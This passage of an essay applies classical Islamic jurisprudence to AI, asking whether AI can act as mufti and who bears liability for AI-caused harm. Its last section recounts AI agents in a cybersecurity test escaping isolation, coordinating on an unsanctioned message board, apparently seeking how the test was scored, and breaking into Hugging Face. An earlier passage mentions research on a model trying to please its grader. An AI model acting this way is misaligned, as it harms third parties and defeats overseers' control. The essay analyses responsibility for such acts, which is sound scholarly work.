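Jurists have also lowered the standard of learning for muftis before. In Fazal's account, jurists up to the time of al-Ghazali generally expected a mufti to be a *mujtahid*, someone able to derive rulings from the sources himself. Al-Amidi accepted a jurist who could derive them by the methods of an existing school. Ibn al-Salah allowed a jurist who merely followed others to give fatwas where nobody better was available. By the middle of the thirteenth century such muftis had become common, and Ibn Daqiq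 al-'Id (d. 1302) argued that stricter conditions would cause hardship. He accepted any upright person who knew the teaching of his school.

A model that reliably reported Shafi'i teachings would come close to meeting Ibn Daqiq al-'Id's standard of knowledge, but the condition of uprightness would be harder for it to meet.

### Who answers for the fatwa?

Uprightness matters in practice because most people who consult a mufti cannot check his answer, and his fear of God gives them a reason to trust him. Jurists rejected hadith reports from children partly because a child who knows he won't be punished has less to stop him from lying. If accountability served only to secure this trust, something else might replace it, such as regular testing or supervision by scholars. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, called for such supervision at a conference in Cairo in August 2025. Fazal reports that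 he wanted fatwa councils, rather than technology companies, to oversee AI fatwa systems.

Accountability also matters apart from accuracy, because a mufti tells people what God requires of them, and somebody has to answer to God for having said it. In *Resolving Family Issues*, ‘Ayyad writes that "AI does not bear the responsibility of a mufti". He also objects that a chatbot has only what someone types, while a question about whether a divorce has taken effect may have years of quarrels behind it, and the couple may need a mediator more than a ruling.

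In a paper for the Cairo conference, Ahmad al-Nur al-Hallu, the Mufti of Chad, also named the loss of religious responsibility as one of four main dangers of AI. The others were the loss of human context, biased algorithms and the absence of reasoning based on the law's purposes.

Abdelnour (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ ve İnanç*, accepts that AI may one day seem more knowledgeable than any human being, but argues that knowledge alone does not give moral authority. He writes that people can delegate tasks but not their accountability. In his view, someone who asks for religious guidance wants to know who vouches for the answer, who will answer for it if it does harm, and above all who will take responsibility for it before God.

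Progress in AI does not weaken this argument. In a related argument, The Week says that giving AI authority over knowledge reverses the proper order because AI lacks taklif. But Abdelnour's argument shows only that an accountable person must take responsibility for a fatwa, not how much of the work a machine may do. He welcomes a system that could search thousands of classical texts for a scholar in seconds.

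Muftis already consult biomedical scientists about matters such as organ transplants and cloning, as Fazal describes. The scholar Mohammed Ghaly calls these scientists "co-muftis" because they now influence the rulings as well as supply facts. An AI assistant could acquire the same kind of influence. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, says that AI must stay in a supporting role, but an AI could officially have that role and still determine nearly everything in practice.

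Suppose a mufti signs fifty AI-drafted fatwas without reading them. Dar al-Ifta's list requires one person to have both the knowledge and the accountability, but here the mufti has supplied only the accountability. By that standard these are not proper fatwas, even if all fifty are correct. Whether the AI is acting as an assistant or as the mufti depends on how much the human understands of what he signs. If he had read each draft, checked its sources and asked the questioner about anything unclear, the fatwas would be his, even if he had not written any of them.

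More broadly, Fazal thinks contemporary jurists focus too much on the *content* of AI's answers, such as whether they are accurate or harmful, and too little on the *form* of juristic reasoning. He sees giving fatwas as a practice of people with bodies who live in a particular community and answer to it. This criticism is fair to Allam and to Dar al-Ifta's ruling, but less fair to ‘Ayyad, who describes a fatwa as a trust.

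Fazal also says that classical theory insisted on a human mufti, but he notes that the classical jurists never considered any other kind. An assumption that nobody had reason to question carries less weight than a considered rule. He cites muftis such as Sa'eid Farhan, who argue that the classical conditions presuppose a human being and that a lifeless machine could never meet them. Even without this broader argument, a machine that is not a mukallaf fails the condition that a mufti be accountable. Whether the classical jurists would have accepted a machine that was a mukallaf is a separate question.

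If a machine did become an accountable, upright Muslim, that condition would no longer exclude it, and jurists would have to judge it on the quality of its answers.

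## Who answers for what an AI does

When a machine harms someone, people may ask who is to blame and who must pay. Islamic law treats these questions separately, because liability to compensate a victim, called *daman*, does not require sin.

In al-Zarkashi's example, a guardian or an owner pays for what a child or an animal destroys, although neither the child nor the animal can sin. By contrast, an archer who shoots at his enemy and misses has sinned but owes no compensation, because he wounded no one.

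The child and the animal are less alike than al-Zarkashi's example suggests, because a child has a dhimma to which a debt can attach and an animal does not. *Yapay Zekâ Robotlara Ahlâkî ve Hukukî Statü Tanınması Problematiği* (Görgülü and Kesgin, 2021) explains that children and the insane bear no criminal responsibility but are liable for damage, which their legal representatives pay on their behalf. *Yapay Zekâ Üzerine Fıkhî Bir Analiz* (Altun, 2023), a Turkish study of whether AI is a mukallaf, also states the animal owner's duty more narrowly than al-Zarkashi's example does. The owner pays if he was careless, for instance if he left an animal loose when he should have tied it up. Otherwise nobody pays, because a hadith exempts the harm that animals do by themselves.

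AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, make the same distinction for AI developers, who they say answer to God and should also face enforceable liability in this life. They compare developers to physicians, whom Islamic law held liable for foreseeable harm. They also discuss a 1996 American law that protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and argue that legal immunity does not make a company morally innocent.

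Compensation and sin also differ when several people are at fault. Three men who wreck a cart can divide its price among them, but sin does not divide this way. In a well-known hadith, whoever starts an evil practice bears the sin of those who follow it, without lessening theirs. None of these authors says so, but it seems to follow that even if a machine could be guilty, its developer would be no less guilty.

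### The archer who dies before his arrow lands

Before blaming someone for a result, a theologian had to decide whether it was that person's act. The Mu'tazila used *tawlid* (generation) for one act producing another, as when a turning hand turns the key it holds. *Yapay Zekâda Eylemin Teolojik Açıdan Sorumluluğu* (Can, 2025) traces the theory to Bishr ibn al-Mu'tamir (d. 825).

A hard case for the theory is an archer who aims, releases his arrow and dies while it is still in the air. The arrow then kills a man. The theologians disagreed about whose act the arrow's flight was:

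| Who held the view | Whose act it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most Mu'tazila | The archer's | His power and aim produced it |
| Al-Nazzam (d. 845) | God's | People produce only their own movements |
| Mu'ammar (d. 830) | The instrument's | Bodies act by their own natures |
| Thumama | Nobody's | A dead man cannot act, and God does no evil |
| Ash'aris and Maturidis | God's | Human power does not reach beyond the body |

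Most Mu'tazila thought it was enough that the archer had done everything necessary while he was alive. The bow and arrow were only his means. According to Can, they would attribute an act to a man even if it happened a hundred years after his death. Their evidence was that results vary with a person's strength and purpose. A stone flies in the direction someone throws it, and a man hits harder when he wants to hurt someone.

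Thumama, the Mu'tazili who limited taklif to those with unavoidable knowledge of God, denied that such results were human acts. Al-Shahrastani (d. 1153), a historian of religious sects, adds that Thumama thought they had no agent at all. He did not want to attribute an act to a corpse or an evil act to God, and he could find no other possible agent. Mu'ammar avoids this difficulty by making the arrow the agent, but the arrow is not a sinner because it does not choose what it does.

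The Ash'aris used a Mu'tazili principle to argue against the theory. If power over an act means power over its opposite, then an archer with power over an arrow's flight could also stop it, but he can't. The Maturidis agreed that God creates the flight, the wound and the death. But according to Can, they still held that a person who intends a result and sets up its causes is responsible for it, so he owes compensation in this world and deserves punishment in the next.

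Can finds no clear answer among the Ash'aris about responsibility for generated acts, and concludes that they leave punishment or forgiveness to God. This reading probably makes them sound more doubtful than they were. Ash'ari jurists did not acquit murderers on the ground that God had created the wound. An archer who shoots a man still acquired the act of releasing the arrow and meant to hit him, so an Ash'ari can hold the archer accountable for that.

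### Whether developers are like the archer

Can thinks AI developers are in much the same position as the archer. A Mu'tazili could treat what an AI does as an extension of human power, and a Maturidi would look at the choices and intentions of the people who made it. He concludes that, on either view, the scientists who create an AI answer for what it does, including its autonomous acts. He acknowledges that neither school discussed AI and that he is assuming they would take a similar approach to it.

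He worries that responsibility could disappear among the many people involved. Suppose a drone kills a civilian. One company made the drone, another installed its autonomous system and a third developed the algorithm that made the decision, so each can blame the others. Medicine has a similar problem. *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 book chapter, proposes that the medical team, the licensing institution and the AI's developers could be liable as well as the treating physician.

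According to Can, good intentions or a lack of knowledge might excuse a person, but neither excuses developers. In his view, an intention to benefit humanity is good only once the developer has eliminated every danger. He also argues that scientists have discussed AI's possible dangers so thoroughly that they know enough to be responsible.

The claim about knowledge is the weakest part of Can's argument. He himself says that AI systems are too complex for people to always understand or control. Developers know that a model might deceive someone or break into a computer, much as a shipbuilder knows that ships can sink, but that is very different from knowing how a particular model works and what it is aiming at. Højmark and colleagues had to run experiments to find out whether o3 was trying to please its grader, and they would not have needed to if its developers had known its purposes in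 detail.

Someone who knows only in general that an act is dangerous can still be guilty of carelessness. A man who shoots arrows across a foggy road knows he may hit a traveller, even though he can't see one. He is to blame for shooting, but he has not tried to kill anybody. Similarly, a developer who releases a model without testing it may be reckless without intending any of the harm it does.

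The standard for good intentions is also too strict. Nobody could innocently make a car or a medicine if they first had to remove every danger. AbuTaleb and colleagues' comparison with physicians is more reasonable, because it makes people liable for harm they could have foreseen.

Even with perfect knowledge, another difficulty would remain, because an arrow makes no choices. Al-Mutairi (2025), in *Criminal liability for crimes of autonomous artificial intelligence*, cites a legal maxim that when one person does something directly and another causes it indirectly, the ruling attaches to the direct doer. The explanation he quotes defines the indirect cause as the person whose act leads to the result only through the act of another free agent. If one man digs a pit and another pushes a traveller into it, the second man is the killer.

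If an AI does not choose freely, no other agent comes between the developer and the harm, and the comparison with the archer holds. But if the AI has ikhtiyar, its act is its own. The Mu'tazila would have particular reason to say so, since they based accountability on a person's power to do otherwise. Using tawlid to show that the developer alone is responsible therefore assumes that the AI did not choose freely. Can's conclusion about autonomous acts is plausible if "autonomous" means that nobody was operating the AI, but not if it means that the AI chose freely.

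### A tool, an animal, a slave or a child

Altun looks for what an AI most resembles in classical law, and treats a simple program as a tool. A tool has no dhimma, so its owner is liable for the damage it causes.

The comparison with a tool also works for some sales. Some jurists accept purchases from automated shops as sales in which the parties exchange goods and money without speaking. Altun objects that both parties to such a sale must be able to consent, and a machine can't. He suggests treating the machine as an intermediary between the customer and the human seller, who has already set the price and described the goods. The comparison with a tool is less convincing when the software itself decides what to sell and at what price. For this reason, Altun concentrates on AI that acts independently rather than on simple programs.

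Some jurists compare that kind of AI to a trained animal. A search dog usually does what its handler taught it, but it may bite a passer-by. By analogy, the owner of an AI would pay for harm caused by his negligence. Altun objects that animals, unlike machines, are living things with feelings. That difference doesn't obviously affect who should pay for an injury, though it would matter if someone were mistreating the AI.

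A bigger difference is that nobody designed the dog. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what to expect, and a breeder can't change a dog's character after selling it. An AI company can change its product overnight with an update, without the owner knowing. A rule based only on the owner's negligence would let the company escape liability. Under Al-Mutairi's rules, the owner pays for damage that results from his fault while the AI is in his possession, for example by failing to step in when he should. Its makers and programmers are also liable because they profit from it, under the maxim that whoever takes the gain bears the loss.

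The comparison with a slave appeals to some jurists because classical law treated slaves as both persons and property. A slave had duties of belief and worship, but his owner could sell him. A slave who damaged someone's property paid from his own money if he had any. Otherwise, Altun explains, the owner sold him to cover the loss or gave him to the victim.

This remedy would not work well for software. An owner who gave up a slave lost something valuable, but a company that surrenders one copy of a program can make another in seconds. The slave was also a human being and a mukallaf, so anyone who compares an AI to a slave is assuming a status for the AI that they would have to prove. Görgülü and Kesgin suspect that people who propose slave status for robots tacitly accept the robots as human. They also report the objection that slavery is a disgrace the law should not revive.

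Al-Mutairi, unlike Altun, compares AI to a child, because neither an AI nor a child can bear criminal liability. Görgülü and Kesgin reject the comparison, arguing that humans and machines belong to different levels of creation and that a child can be liable for damage while a robot can't. The second reason is stronger, because the first relies on a ranking of creatures that does not by itself determine who is liable.

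Görgülü and Kesgin cite Hanafi jurists who held that every human being is born with a dhimma, and Jiwan held the same view. This contradicts Altun, who writes that children have no dhimma and that all jurists agree on this. If Altun were right, a child would be much more like a machine. Even so, a guardian doesn't design the child, and his role normally ends when the child grows up, whereas nobody expects a company to give an AI independence at a certain age.

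Altun concludes that it isn't yet clear which comparison is right. The rule about animals seems the most useful for compensation, provided the maker can be liable as well as the owner. None of the comparisons shows that an AI can sin.

### Giving an AI a legal personality

Lawmakers could give an AI legal personality, which companies already have, instead of looking for an old category to put it in. The AI could then own money and pay for the damage it caused. According to Görgülü and Kesgin, classical jurists did not develop a general theory of legal persons, but some modern scholars find the idea in how those jurists treated the state treasury, charitable endowments and mosques. Some Maliki and Shafi'i jurists allowed a person to leave property to a mosque itself. Hanafis generally thought a mosque could not own anything, although people could leave money for its upkeep.

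In 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Altun thinks the purpose was more to compensate victims fairly than to recognise robots as independent persons. He finds that AI is not a mukallaf but supports giving it a legal personality like a company's. Görgülü and Kesgin oppose this. They say that a person acquires a dhimma by being born human and that the dhimma covers worship as well as debts. They add that even a company can act only through people.

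The jurists whose arguments Al-Mutairi reports also disagree about the practical effects of electronic personality. Supporters fear that without it, companies would stop developing useful robots because they would have to pay for everything the robots did. Opponents expect manufacturers and users to use it to escape liability and to care less about how safe the robot is.

An AI with no money can't compensate anyone, so making it the only party liable would just protect the company. If the company had to set aside enough money for the AI before releasing it, victims might be better off than with a long lawsuit. But an insurance fund could do the same without making the AI a legal person. Görgülü and Kesgin think such a fund is worth discussing.

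Legal personality would not make an AI accountable before God, because a parliament can decide whose money pays for an accident but can't impose taklif. An endowment, for example, may own an orchard and owe the gardener his wages, but nobody thinks it has to fast in Ramadan or could go to hell.

Some jurists argue that AI is a mukallaf. According to Altun, they cite Sophia, a robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, and a post on its Twitter account that asked for treatment as a human being and not as a pet or a slave. The citizenship shows only that a government decided to grant it. The post is no better evidence that the robot is accountable before God than a model's promise to obey God would be.

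Altun quotes al-Taftazani's remark that even if an animal had reason, it would have no obligations, because it has no dhimma. A state could not give a rational AI the dhimma it lacks, only create a financial arrangement and call it a dhimma. The Hanafis traced the dhimma to God's covenant with the descendants of Adam, and no state can add a machine to that covenant.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

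In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. In November the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. None of the Muslim authors discussed here wrote about this case, so what follows is a new application of their principles.

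Compensation is simpler here than in the drone example, because one company made, owned and ran the agents. Under the rules Al-Mutairi sets out, OpenAI could owe compensation as a negligent owner or as a maker that profits from its product. In criminal law he would go further and presume an owner responsible until the owner proves otherwise. Under the rule about animals, the company would have to pay only if it had been careless, like an owner who left a gate open. California's allegation is fairly close to this.

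It is harder to decide whose act the break-in was. The Mu'tazila attributed the arrow's flight to the archer partly because it followed his aim, but these agents did something that OpenAI's safeguards should have prevented. A Mu'tazili might still attribute the break-in to the people who started the test, just as he might attribute an injury to a man who kicked a stone downhill without looking. He would then have to ask what they knew. In Can's account, the Maturidi school holds a person responsible for a result he intended. If nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, any sin would have to lie in how its staff prepared and supervised the test.

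Any sin would also have to belong to particular people, because the company can owe money but can't sin. An employee who knew that the agents could escape their isolation and ran the test anyway would be accountable before God, but a colleague who had good reason to think the safeguards worked would not.

Unlike arrows, the agents exchanged information and pursued a common aim. If they also chose freely, they were the direct doers and the developers were at most an indirect cause. Altun cites the caliph Umar, who had a whole group put to death for killing one man, to suggest that an AI's maker, seller and user could be liable together. Umar's case is arguably closer to that of the agents, who carried out the attack together, whereas a maker and a user may never have met.

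But pursuing an aim together does not prove free choice. Some agents used the message board without joining the attack, but small differences in what each agent had read might explain this, so it does not show that any of them could have done otherwise. The agents would also have had to meet the other conditions of taklif, including understanding that God forbade what they were doing, and wanting to know how a test is scored is not evidence of that understanding.

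If the agents met all the conditions, each would answer to God for its own part in the attack, and those that stayed out would not answer for it. The attackers' guilt would not excuse anyone at OpenAI who had knowingly run an unsafe test, and Hugging Face would still need someone with money to pay for its losses.
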